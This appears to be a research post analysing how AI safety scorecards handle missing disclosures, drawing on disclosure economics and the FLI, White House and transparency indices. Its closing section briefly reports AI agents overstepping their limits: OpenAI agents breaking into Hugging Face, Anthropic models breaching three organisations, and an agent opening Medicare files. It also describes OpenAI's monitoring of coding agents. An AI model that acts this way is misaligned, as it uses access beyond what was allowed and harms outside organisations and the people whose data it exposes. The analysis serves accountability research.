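OpenAI and Meta both disclosed how their outside tests relate to internal use, though FLI mistakenly writes that only OpenAI did. FLI's own grading sheet includes Meta's answer that its tests came first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question blank. FLI recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand, but made no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which may do exactly what OpenAI does. A company that sees this learns that leaving a question blank is safer than giving an unflattering answer. Z.ai, which got an F in Risk Assessment after answering a plain "no" on outside testing, may have drawn the same conclusion.

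OpenAI also admitted that it has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside authority if one of its models turns out to be too dangerous to release under its own framework. FLI's grading sheet cites the survey as its only source for this. Google DeepMind answered that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments where appropriate, which leaves it a lot of discretion. Like the corrections that companies add to their system cards, these answers are fairly believable because they don't flatter the company.

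Meta used the survey to describe its whistleblowing policy, which is open to all its personnel. The public can read only a summary in the company's code of conduct. FLI asked companies with private policies why they keep them private, but Meta gave no reason in its answer. Meta also wrote that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of its safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. That could be awkward for an employee whose concern is about the Chief AI Officer. FLI scored Meta's whistleblowing policy 0 out of 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

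FLI rates the quality of each whistleblowing policy on 29 points, and the survey can matter a great deal here:

| Company | Quality score (out of 10) | What FLI based it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from December 2025 |

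Google DeepMind's unpublished policy scores 5.6 on quality, and OpenAI's published one scores 5.4, though FLI separately marks Google DeepMind down for access to the policy. Readers can check OpenAI's quality score against the text of its policy, but Google DeepMind's depends on whether the company described its policy correctly.

xAI's score shows that answering is no guarantee of a good result. It also shows that the effects of a survey can outlast it, since FLI still used xAI's old answers after the company stopped responding.

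### Do companies score higher because they answer?

In both December 2025 and July 2026, every company that answered FLI's survey scored higher overall than every company that didn't, although in 2026 Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba, which didn't, by only 0.01. The five companies that answered in 2026 averaged 1.83 on the grade-point scale, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Answering may raise a company's score, or companies that would have scored well anyway may be more likely to answer.

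Score changes between these editions don't clearly show whether answering the questionnaire helps a company's score. Two companies changed their behaviour. Meta began to answer and rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI stopped and fell from 1.17 to 0.65. But DeepSeek didn't answer either time and fell by more than xAI, from 1.02 to 0.47, and Z.ai answered both times and still lost 0.24 points. Meta's and xAI's scores also changed for other reasons. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of minors.

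A better test is to compare scores in the Current Harms domain, where the survey hardly matters. Most of that domain covers safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking and military use, and none of the survey questions is about these. If answering were the main reason for the higher scores, the gap between companies that answered and those that didn't should be much smaller in this domain than overall. With letter grades converted to points, the companies that answered average 1.82 in the domain and the rest average 0.60. That gap of 1.22 is almost the same as the gap of 1.25 in the overall scores.

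In Governance & Accountability, where the whistleblowing answers count, the gap is 1.43. The extra 0.2 might be the effect of the survey, but with nine companies it could easily be chance. Each domain makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so 0.2 points in one domain would add less than 0.04 to the total. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore probably comes from the kind of company that answers. The expected grade could also affect whether a company answers, since one that expects an F has little reason to spend time on the survey.

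This test is imperfect because the reviewers knew which companies had answered, and a cooperative company may have made a better impression on them in every domain. The survey can also make a big difference to a single indicator, as it did for Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy, even if the overall grade barely changes.

The case that taking part raises the score is much stronger for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the first edition in 2023, the researchers collected the evidence themselves, and the average score was 37 out of 100. In 2024 they had the companies file their own reports, and the average rose to 58. In the process, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Each indicator is worth one point, so the new disclosures could account for up to 16.6 of the 21 points. The true share may be smaller, because a disclosure doesn't always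 earn the point and the two editions didn't cover exactly the same companies.

The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, and only seven of the 13 companies filed reports, so the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The average score was about 41, and the companies that filed their own reports scored higher. Part of their lead is probably a direct result of filing, given how much companies disclosed in 2024. But the 2024 figure of 16.6 points comes from companies that were willing to take part. A company may refuse because it has less to report or more to hide, so it might gain much less by filing.

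The cleanest way to separate the two explanations would be to score the same company on the same indicators twice, once from public sources alone and once with its own report. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions can't do this, because the indicators and the companies' participation changed at the same time. Nor does the fall in the average from 58 to 41 show that companies became more secretive by 17 points. Some may have become more secretive, but the two averages aren't comparable, because the 2024 reports came mostly from the companies, while researchers had to fill in almost half of the 2025 reports themselves.

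## How do ratings score missing information, and how much does the rule change the result?

When a grader finds no information about a practice, zero scoring gives the company no credit, as if the practice did not exist. Unknown scoring leaves the indicator open, so the company's total becomes a range. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. On a scorecard of companies' promises to the White House, Apple gets 13% under zero scoring, but its score could be anywhere from 13% to 100% if every zero counts as unknown.

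### A scorecard that counts silence as zero

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies had followed through. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. They used only what companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not affect the scores.

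OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with 4 (13%). The average was about 53%, though it differs slightly between the long version of the paper and the abridged one that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings. Salesforce's score is 47% in a chart in the long version and 50% in the abridged one, but the ticks in Salesforce's own table add up to 53%.

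Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). They call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores are ones, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The team settled the other 117 scores by discussion, an average of about seven indicators per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and OpenAI and Anthropic are only one indicator apart, which is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

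Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The companies promised to protect children, for example, without saying how. The researchers gave Meta this point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for helpful steps even if a company also did things that worked against the commitment.

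### What a zero can mean

A company gets a zero if its documents fall short of the standard or if the researchers found no relevant documents. Only one of the eight commitments includes a promise to publish anything, so a company could be keeping the other seven without telling the public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it fair to judge the companies by what they publish because the companies made their commitments so publicly.

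A zero can also mean that the researchers missed something. They searched by hand and with an AI tool and reviewed hundreds of documents, but they warn that their collection is incomplete, partly because companies take documents down or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

Some zeros are hard to interpret as failures. IBM sells its clients security services that would help protect model weights. But it doesn't clearly say that it uses such measures when it trains its own Granite models, so Wang and colleagues gave it zero on all three indicators for weight security. It would be odd if IBM neglected its own systems, but its documents don't rule that out.

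The indicator on sharing information with governments is even harder to meet, because a company gets the point only if public evidence shows that it shared nonpublic information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got it, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Another company could tell the government just as much in confidence and still get a zero.

However, companies can sometimes earn a point on thin evidence. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they belong to the institute's consortium. That membership earned Apple one of its four points.

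### Questions that don't apply

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. For nine of those eleven, Wang and colleagues give reasons covering 27 cases. They found nothing relevant in 15 of them, and the documents fell short in the other 12. FLI leaves weight security out of its index for lack of information, so a company that discloses nothing about it loses points with Wang and colleagues but not with FLI.

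The average for weight security in the body of the abridged version is 22.9%, which can't be right. If eleven companies got zero and none of the other five got more than 66.7%, the average can't be higher than 20.8%. The five companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, so the average is 16.7%.

The mistake probably comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. In the long version, Palantir's table shows all three points for weight security, awarded by default because, as far as the researchers know, the company doesn't develop frontier models. Its published score counts those three indicators as zeros. Adding the three points would raise the score to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. If this is what happened, a question that hardly applies to one company moved the weight-security average of all 16 companies by six percentage points.

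Watermarking (marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them) has the opposite problem. It has the highest average, at 92%, and 14 companies got full marks. But Wang and colleagues count only eight companies that make image or audio models, and the other eight got their points without doing anything. The average among the eight that make such models is about 84%.

Watermarking makes up four of the 30 indicators, or 13% of the total. A company with text-only models that published nothing would therefore score 13%, the same as Apple, which makes image models and got no points for watermarking. Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, got 4 of its 11 points from this rule. Without the watermarking indicators, its score would fall from 37% to 27%, while Anthropic's would fall only from 80% to 77%.

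Inflection also got a zero on an indicator that didn't apply to it. The White House asked companies to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Inflection had no existing programme and started a new one, so it earned the point for new bounties but not the point for expanding an existing programme. It would be more consistent to drop every indicator that doesn't apply to a company and calculate its percentage from the rest.

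### Scoring the blanks as unknown

Suppose a company is known to meet *k* of the 30 indicators and another *u* are unknown. Its true score then lies between *k*/30, if it meets none of the unknown indicators, and (*k* + *u*)/30, if it meets all of them.

If every zero means "unknown", Apple has met 4 indicators and might have met the other 26, so its score could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. OpenAI's could be anywhere from 83% to 100%. Because these ranges overlap, the scorecard no longer shows which company has kept more of its commitments. The same is true of any other pair, because every company's range ends at 100%.

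This is too generous, since many of the zeros are based on evidence. The long version of the paper gives a reason for each score, so readers can tell whether a company's documents fell short or the researchers found nothing. Apple got 12 of its 26 zeros because its documents fell short. For example, it has a bug bounty, but the bounty doesn't cover AI systems. For the other 14, the researchers write that they found no relevant evidence.

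Three of those 14 indicators are about public reporting, such as whether the company has said what its models should not be used for. A company that publishes nothing has failed to report, so these three stay at zero. That leaves Apple with 11 unknown indicators and a range of 13% to 50%. OpenAI has only one unknown indicator, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and its range of 83% to 87% is clearly above Apple's.

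The table shows the results for eight companies, based on the reasons Wang and colleagues give. "Not met" includes both missing public reports and documents that fell short. The average in the last column excludes the unknown indicators.

| Company | Met | Not met | Unknown | Zero scoring | Unknown scoring | Known indicators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 4 | 1 | 83% | 83–87% | 86% |
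| Anthropic | 24 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 80–87% | 86% |
| Google | 23 | 4 | 3 | 77% | 77–87% | 85% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 7 | 1 | 73% | 73–77% | 76% |
| Amazon | 20 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 67–87% | 83% |
| Meta | 20 | 10 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Inflection | 11 | 13 | 6 | 37% | 37–57% | 46% |
| Apple | 4 | 15 | 11 | 13% | 13–50% | 21% |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon each have four indicators rated "not met". Their published scores range from 83% to 67%, and all of that difference comes from indicators on which the researchers found no information. Amazon might have kept as many of its commitments as OpenAI, or five fewer.

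Amazon and Meta both have a published score of 67%. Meta's score stays at 67% because the researchers cite a document for each of its ten zeros, but they found nothing for six of Amazon's ten zeros.

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table depends much less on the scoring rule. Apple and Inflection would stay behind the other six companies even if they met every unknown indicator. But their ranges of possible scores overlap, so Inflection's lead over Apple does depend on the rule.

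These ranges depend on how one sorts the zeros, and some could go either way. Apple says that it red-teams its models (has people attack them to find weaknesses), but not which risks this covers. The table counts this as "not met", although Apple may well have covered the right ones. The reason given for one zero only lists the safety evaluations that Apple reports, without mentioning anything missing. Apple probably lost the point because it reported no tests for chemical and biological weapons, since IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia lost the same point for that.

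Other indicators arguably belong under "not met" rather than "unknown". Two of Amazon's six unknowns cover prizes for reporting flaws and programmes that teach the public about AI, which a company would normally advertise. If both count as "not met", Amazon can reach at most 80% and is behind OpenAI again, so the order of the two companies depends on how a reader interprets these two unknowns.

The top of a range is rarely the most likely value. Apple would reach 50% only if it did all 11 unknown things and published evidence of none of them. But a range shows readers how much of a low score comes from missing information. Wang and colleagues could have published a range fairly easily because they had already written down a reason for every zero.

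Asking the companies could narrow the ranges. According to Wang and colleagues, in 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine's conclusions largely agreed with the scorecard, though the replies were brief.

### Leaving the blanks out of the average

A grader who wants a single number could instead average only the known indicators, which gives *k*/(30 − *u*). Apple has met 4 of its 19 known indicators, so it would get 21%. This amounts to assuming that a company meets the unknown indicators at the same rate as the known ones. That is doubtful, because companies have more reason to write about what they do well.

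The method also changes the order of the companies. Amazon rises from 67% to 83% and overtakes Microsoft, which gets 76% even though it met two more indicators.

A company can raise its score by publishing less, because indicators it has published nothing about are left out of the calculation. Meta and Amazon both met 20 indicators, but Meta gets 67% and Amazon gets 83%, because Meta published something about the ten indicators it missed. Wang and colleagues gave Meta zeros on two of the weight-security indicators because it had announced a plan to detect insider threats but hadn't shown that it carried the plan out. If Meta had said nothing, both indicators would have been left out and its score would have been 71%. If missing information were scored as zero, Meta would have gotten 67% either way.

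If every zero counts as unknown, the only known indicators are the ones a company has met, so all 16 companies get 100% and the method cannot distinguish between them.

### How FLI's reviewers handle missing evidence

The Future of Life Institute has no fixed rule for missing evidence and lets its reviewers decide how much weight to give it. The reviewers responded differently to the lack of information about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some noted the absence of whistleblower incidents and treated it as a mildly good sign, although a company might have no incidents on record because its employees have no safe way to complain. All three companies got an F for governance, but each reviewer's grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers who commented more favourably also gave better grades.

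Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and FLI writes that their ratings on safety frameworks largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Reviewers thus seem to have partly used Chinese law to fill in for the missing frameworks. Considering the law is reasonable, but it only shows what a company has to do, not whether the company does it. The law also can't explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- on safety frameworks while DeepSeek got an F, since all three operate under it.

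Z.ai answered "no" on outside testing and got an F in Risk Assessment, the same grade as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which didn't return the survey. Readers therefore can't tell from an F whether a company admitted to a gap or didn't answer. If missing answers were scored as unknown, Z.ai would get a zero for outside testing before release, while the other three would be marked unknown. But outside testing is only one of six indicators in the domain, so the reviewers may have had other reasons for Z.ai's grade.

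xAI also didn't return the survey, but it got a D- for Risk Assessment rather than an F. It had published some evaluations, though FLI says they have "gaping holes" because they include no data on whether xAI's models can do AI research.

FLI sometimes treats missing evidence as proof that something doesn't exist when it makes recommendations. The report says there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and recommends that the company build one. It also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without executives' approval, and recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority. The team and the body may in fact not exist, but the stated evidence supports only asking the companies to disclose whether they do.

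Because the six domains count equally, we can estimate how much missing evidence could change an overall grade. Mistral has the lowest score (0.33) and an empty column for Risk Assessment. The top grade, an A+, is worth 4.3 on FLI's scale, so replacing Mistral's F in that domain would add at most 0.72 points. That would raise Mistral to 1.05, above Z.ai (0.88) but below Meta (1.32). If Mistral also got an A+ in Governance & Accountability, it would reach 1.76 and pass Meta but still trail Google DeepMind (2.01). Missing evidence in these two domains could therefore explain why Mistral is last, but not why it trails the three leaders.

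## When is a company's silence evidence that it is not complying?

A company's silence is evidence of failure only if failing companies are silent more often than complying ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often. Mistral's empty column would be strong evidence of poor testing if every company that tests its models reported doing so, but some test without reporting it, so the evidence is weaker.

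In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 run a certain safety test and 100 don't. Of those that run it, 40% publish nothing about it. Of those that don't, 90% publish nothing and the rest admit that they haven't run it. A grader who reads only published documents finds 130 silent companies, 40 of which run the test. A silent company therefore has a 31% chance of running it, compared with 50% for a company picked at random. Silence is evidence against a company here, but a grader who gave every silent company a zero would be wrong about almost a third of them.

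A silent company is more likely to have run the test when most companies run it. If 160 of the 200 companies ran the test, 64 of them would be silent, along with 36 of the other 40, so a silent company would have a 64% chance of having run it. The starting odds are different here, but silence is equally strong evidence in both cases.

Complying companies also have better reasons to keep quiet about some practices than about others. The table uses invented percentages for four indicators from the White House scorecard. In each row, half the companies comply, and 90% of those that don't are silent.

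| Indicator | Why a complying company might be silent | Complying companies that are silent | Chance that a silent company complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety evaluations | No reason, because complying means publishing | 0% | 0% |
| Bug bounty | Hardly any reason, because outsiders have to know about it | 5% | 5% |
| Outside red-teaming | Its agreement with the testers may be confidential | 40% | 31% |
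| Security of model weights | Details might help a thief | 80% | 47% |

Wang and colleagues, who compiled the scorecard, point out that companies have an incentive to publicise their bounties because publicity brings in more reports. If a careful search finds no bounty, the company almost certainly doesn't have one. A similar search that found nothing about weight security would barely change the odds that the company had it in place.

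Nobody knows how often complying companies stay silent, but it is probably quite often, because companies in the 2024 transparency index released a lot of information they had not previously published. A complying company can also look silent because a grader overlooked a document.

### The argument that silence reveals the worst

Some economists have argued for a much stronger conclusion, that a silent company must be among the worst. Hotz and Xiao, who study the disclosure of product quality, credit Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with independently starting this argument in 1981. Both were writing about sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

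To apply the argument to AI companies, suppose that their safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company knows its own level, can prove it without giving anything up, and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. Readers know all of this.

1. If every company is silent, readers can only assume the average, 0.5. A company at 0.8 looks worse than it is, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 0.5.
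2. The silent companies now lie between 0 and 0.5, and readers assume their average, 0.25. Every company above 0.25 does better by publishing.
3. The average of the remaining silent companies is 0.125, so those above 0.125 publish as well.

The average halves each time, and after ten rounds only companies below 0.001 are still silent. Economists call this "unraveling". In practice, companies and readers can work out in advance where it ends, so it doesn't have to take ten rounds.

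If AI companies behaved this way, zero scoring would be right. But nearly every company would also publish nearly everything, and the many blanks in the Future of Life Institute's survey show that they don't. Other industries have the same puzzle. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) begin their review of the theory by asking why unraveling doesn't lead sellers to disclose voluntarily.

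### When publishing has a cost

A company may stay silent because disclosure would take staff time, reveal a trade secret that competitors could copy, or risk helping an attacker. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) worked out what happens when disclosure has a downside for the company.

If the cost is *c*, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1, and companies below some cutoff *t* stay silent, readers give a silent company the average of that group, *t*/2. A company exactly at the cutoff gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. It has no preference between the two, so they must be equal, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

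If *c* is 0.2, companies below 0.4 stay silent. They make up 40% of all companies, and their average quality is 0.2. A company at 0.35 would end up with 0.15 (0.35 minus *c*) if it published, so it stays silent and gets the silent companies' average of 0.2. Silence is still a bad sign, but a grader who gives every silent company a zero underrates them by 0.2 on average, and the best of them by almost 0.4.

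Once *c* reaches 0.5, no company publishes, so a silent company is, on average, as good as any other. Detailed accounts of how a company protects its model weights might be close to this case, because the best-protected company has as much reason as any other to keep the layout of its defences secret.

### When a company has nothing to publish

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose disclosure wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. He argued that a manager may have no information, and shareholders can't tell such a manager from one who is hiding bad news.

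Suppose that only half of the companies have a result to publish, that publishing is free, and that companies with results below *t* hide them. The silent group then consists of two parts:

- companies with no result, which are half of all companies and have an average quality of 0.5;
- companies with a result below *t*, which are *t*/2 of all companies and have an average quality of *t*/2.

At the cutoff, a company's own quality has to equal the average of the whole silent group:

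*t* = (½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.41. Companies with results below 0.41 stay silent, and the silent companies as a group also average 0.41. About 71% of all companies are silent, but only three in ten of those are hiding a bad result, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

Having nothing to publish is a much worse excuse for an AI company than for a manager without a forecast. If the indicator is whether a company tests its models' ability to help someone make bioweapons, a company with no results because it ran no tests fails that indicator. The excuse is better for things nobody can yet measure well, such as how a model would behave if it believed no one was watching, because even a careful company might have no result worth publishing.

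Unraveling also requires disclosures that readers can verify, but graders have to take most of what AI companies publish on trust. A company that isn't complying can publish a flattering account instead of staying silent. A grader who accepts that account and scores silence as zero will rate the company above one that complies but says nothing.

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Even when disclosure is free and checkable, unraveling depends on readers assuming the worst about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender decided whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it.

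Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information, at least until they got repeated feedback.

The unraveling stops if readers are lenient toward silent companies. If quality is spread evenly and readers give every silent company a score of 0.4, any company below 0.4 does better by staying silent, but the true average of those companies is only 0.2. With this even spread, whatever score readers choose will be twice the silent companies' true average.

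Readers of safety ratings get little feedback, because they seldom find out what a silent company was really doing. Experts may be too lenient as well. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted a lack of known whistleblower incidents in a company's favour. But real companies sometimes have model weights to protect or confidential agreements with a government, which the senders in the experiment did not, so readers should probably be less suspicious of a silent company than of a silent sender.

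A column on VoxEU, a website where economists write about research, cites an earlier version of the experiment and concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Giving a silent company a zero on a scorecard is a blunt way to do this.

### The case for scoring silence as zero

The companies made the White House commitments publicly and got good publicity for them. Wang and colleagues add that the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. A company that accepts credit for a promise has little reason to object when the public asks for evidence that it kept it.

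Companies can also raise a score of zero themselves by publishing more. Wang and colleagues see this as one reason to rely on published evidence. They argue that companies could probably publish somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

Their best example is weight security, where the case for secrecy is strongest. At least one company earned each of the three points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against threats from its own staff, while OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment with controlled access. A company can say that such a programme exists without explaining how to get around it. Answering yes is therefore much less risky than giving a full description, and silence on the yes-or-no question is stronger evidence than the 80% in the table implies.

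Disclosing weak security is more dangerous than disclosing good security, because it tells thieves which companies to target. A company with weak security may therefore be right to keep quiet. But if companies with good security disclose it, most of the silent ones will be those that lack it.

Other scoring rules can reward companies for hiding information, for example by leaving undisclosed items out of the average. Scoring them as unknown is less harmful, but it still gives a silent company a range that includes the best possible score, while a company that admits a failure gets a zero.

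Zero scoring could also become more accurate over time. Suppose it pushes complying companies to publish, so only 10% of them are silent instead of 40%. In the example with even odds, the chance that a silent company complies would fall from 31% to 10%. This works only for companies that care about their score. Mistral first appeared in the index in July 2026, so it has had little to lose so far. Its next grade might show whether being last is enough to make it publish more.

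### The case against

Only one of the White House commitments includes a promise to publish, and it accounts for just 7 of the 30 indicators, such as reporting a model's limitations and the uses for which it is unsuitable. On the other 23, a company can do everything it promised and still get a zero. That could fairly be called a low score for transparency, but Wang and colleagues ask in their title whether companies "make good" on their commitments, which is a question about what the companies did.

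A company may also have no right to publish the evidence on its own. Wang and colleagues mention information that it has shared with a government or another company. One of the index's indicators covers how companies report serious incidents to governments, and the Future of Life Institute judges it by public commitments, policies and track records. If a company had told a regulator about an incident in confidence, its column would look the same as that of a company that had told nobody.

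Silence may also be weak evidence about Chinese companies. The institute gives reviewers its summary of Chinese law so that they don't judge these companies by assumptions from the United States and Europe, where there is more emphasis on voluntary self-governance and public documents. If companies in China show their compliance mainly to regulators, many that comply will be silent in public. If 80% of complying companies and 90% of failing ones were silent, a silent company would have a 47% chance of complying, and its silence would be very weak evidence that it was failing.

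By this argument, a zero would be unfair to a Chinese company, but the company still hasn't earned a point. The argument also fails where the company's only plan is to follow the rules. The institute's report calls it "complete passivity" for a company to defer entirely to the government on how to keep highly advanced AI under control. A Chinese company can also answer foreign graders, as Z.ai has done by returning the institute's survey three times.

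### What companies may withhold under the Seoul pledge

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 companies that agreed to a rule about secrecy by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These original signatories include seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, all except Alibaba and DeepSeek.

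In the seventh commitment of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA's unofficial copy, 2024), companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. They exempt information that would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

The promise lets companies withhold information only "insofar as" publishing it would do disproportionate harm. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the promise limited and wrote that companies wouldn't have to provide any information in such cases, but the exception is narrower than that. A company that can't describe its security measures can still say that it has some, or at least that it is withholding the details. The exception could therefore justify some blanks in Mistral's column,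 but hardly all of them.

The exception's weakness is that the text doesn't say who decides what is disproportionate. Each company decides for itself, and outsiders can't review that decision without seeing the information.

The eighth commitment has no such exception. In it, companies promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models. A company that uses no outside testers should therefore say so, as Z.ai did in its survey. Mistral also signed, but the institute found no public mention of outside testing before release. Mistral may have broken its promise even if such testing took place. It could reply that the commitment doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be public.

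### Scoring openness and practice separately

A grader could avoid part of the problem by publishing separate scores for openness and practice. The openness score can count every blank as zero, because it measures whether companies disclose the information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores openness this way, so it doesn't have to guess what a silent company does.

Separate scores for openness and practice would also treat honest companies better. Z.ai, which answered "no" on outside testing, would get credit for openness and a zero for practice. A company that didn't answer would get a zero for openness, and its practice would stay unknown.

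The practice score would still have blanks, so the grader would need another rule for handling them. The benefit of separate scores would also disappear if the grader averaged them into one grade, as the Future of Life Institute does with its Information Sharing domain and five other domains.

### Marking an indicator "not disclosed"

A grader could instead write "not disclosed" and give no score, which is accurate and takes almost no effort. The AI Agent Index already does this with its "None found" entries.

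The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many readers would judge a "not disclosed" mark too leniently. Scorecards could counter this by printing next to the mark how many competitors disclosed the same thing. In the White House scorecard, 15 of the 16 companies (all but Apple) reported which uses of their models are inappropriate, but only one reported a programme to detect insider threats. "Not disclosed (15 of 16 companies did)" would look much worse than "not disclosed (1 of 16 did)", and it should, because the 15 companies that published have shown that disclosure is feasible.

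Comparing companies' disclosures is less useful if they all withhold the same information. They may all have good reasons to withhold it, or they may all be failing to comply and have no compliant competitor to embarrass them.

### Credit for telling a trusted body

The Seoul signatories also agreed that when they can't publish details, they should share them with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, as appropriate. A grader could give a company credit when one of these actors publicly confirms that it has seen the evidence.

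Letting companies show their evidence in private would make silence more informative, because it would lower the cost of disclosure and leave silent companies with few excuses. In the model with a cost, reducing *c* from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts the share of silent companies from 40% to 10%, and their average quality from 0.2 to 0.05.

The body would have to say what it checked and what it found. An agreement to give a government access to models was enough to earn a point on the White House scorecard, but it doesn't show what the testers saw. Choosing the body is also difficult. Foreign readers may not accept the Chinese government's word about a Chinese company, just as Chinese readers may not accept an American agency's.

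The Seoul text doesn't settle what companies should share with whom. Belfield (2025) raises this question in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, which concerns the period before a model is finished, when the public may have no model card to read. A grader couldn't give this kind of credit consistently until companies and governments agreed on an answer.

### Zero only for broken promises to publish

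Graders guess least when they score silence as zero only where the company promised to publish. Silence then breaks the promise, so they don't have to infer anything about hidden practices. Under this rule, Apple would keep its zeros on the White House scorecard for missing public reports, and OpenAI would keep its zeros for not reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

A company's failure to publish a safety framework is clear evidence of non-compliance if it signed the Seoul commitments, because the signatories promised to publish theirs by the AI summit in France in early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 20 signatories, including four that joined later, but only 12 companies with published policies. So at least eight signatories had not kept the promise at the time of the count.

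Z.ai signed the pledge but had no published framework when the institute graded it in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they weren't original signatories. The institute's safety framework grades don't reflect this difference. Among the signatories, Z.ai got a D- and Mistral an F, while Alibaba and DeepSeek also got one D- and one F between them.

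Under this rule, a company can avoid every zero by promising nothing. Z.ai would get a zero for its missing framework while DeepSeek's score stayed open, though the public knows no more about DeepSeek's policy than about Z.ai's. A grader could reduce this unfairness by showing next to each score how many of the standard pledges the company has signed.

Governments could also write better pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way to hold companies to account, such as requiring each company to report six months later on what it did about every commitment. With that requirement, the promise to publish would have covered all 30 indicators instead of 7. A company could still leave out sensitive details, but it would have to say something about each commitment.

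## How often has practice differed from what companies published?

Nobody knows how often AI companies act differently from what they publish. Outsiders find out only when something goes wrong in public, when an employee leaks it, or when the company admits it. The eight cases in the table show that it does happen, including at the three companies with the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. They involve four kinds of gap:

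- The company made a promise and didn't keep it.
- The company rewrote the promise before it had to act on it.
- The company had a safeguard, but it failed or didn't cover the case.
- The company never published the document.

| Case | Kind of gap | Who brought it to light | Could a grader have known from the company's documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Safeguard failed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No |
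| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Safeguard failed | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's agent opens Medicare files, discovered August 2026 | Safeguard failed | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Promise allegedly not kept | A watchdog group | Partly, because the wording is disputed |
| Promises to the White House, checked in 2024 | Promises kept weakly or not at all | An outside researcher and a whistleblower | Partly |
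| Treatment of whistleblowers at four companies | Mostly promises not kept | Mostly complaints and outside reports | No |
| Pledges to pause at four companies | Promise rewritten | Readers who compared versions | Yes |
| Safety frameworks of Z.ai and Mistral | Document never published | Anyone who looked for them | Yes |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Before the break-in, readers had good reason to think that OpenAI watched its agents closely. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a monitoring system that OpenAI said it used across its standard internal deployments. After each session, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agent's actions and written reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to a person. In June, METR (2026) cited OpenAI's "extensive monitoring" of its internal deployments, which had found relevant incidents. OpenAI had also told FLI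 about the monitoring in its survey answers.

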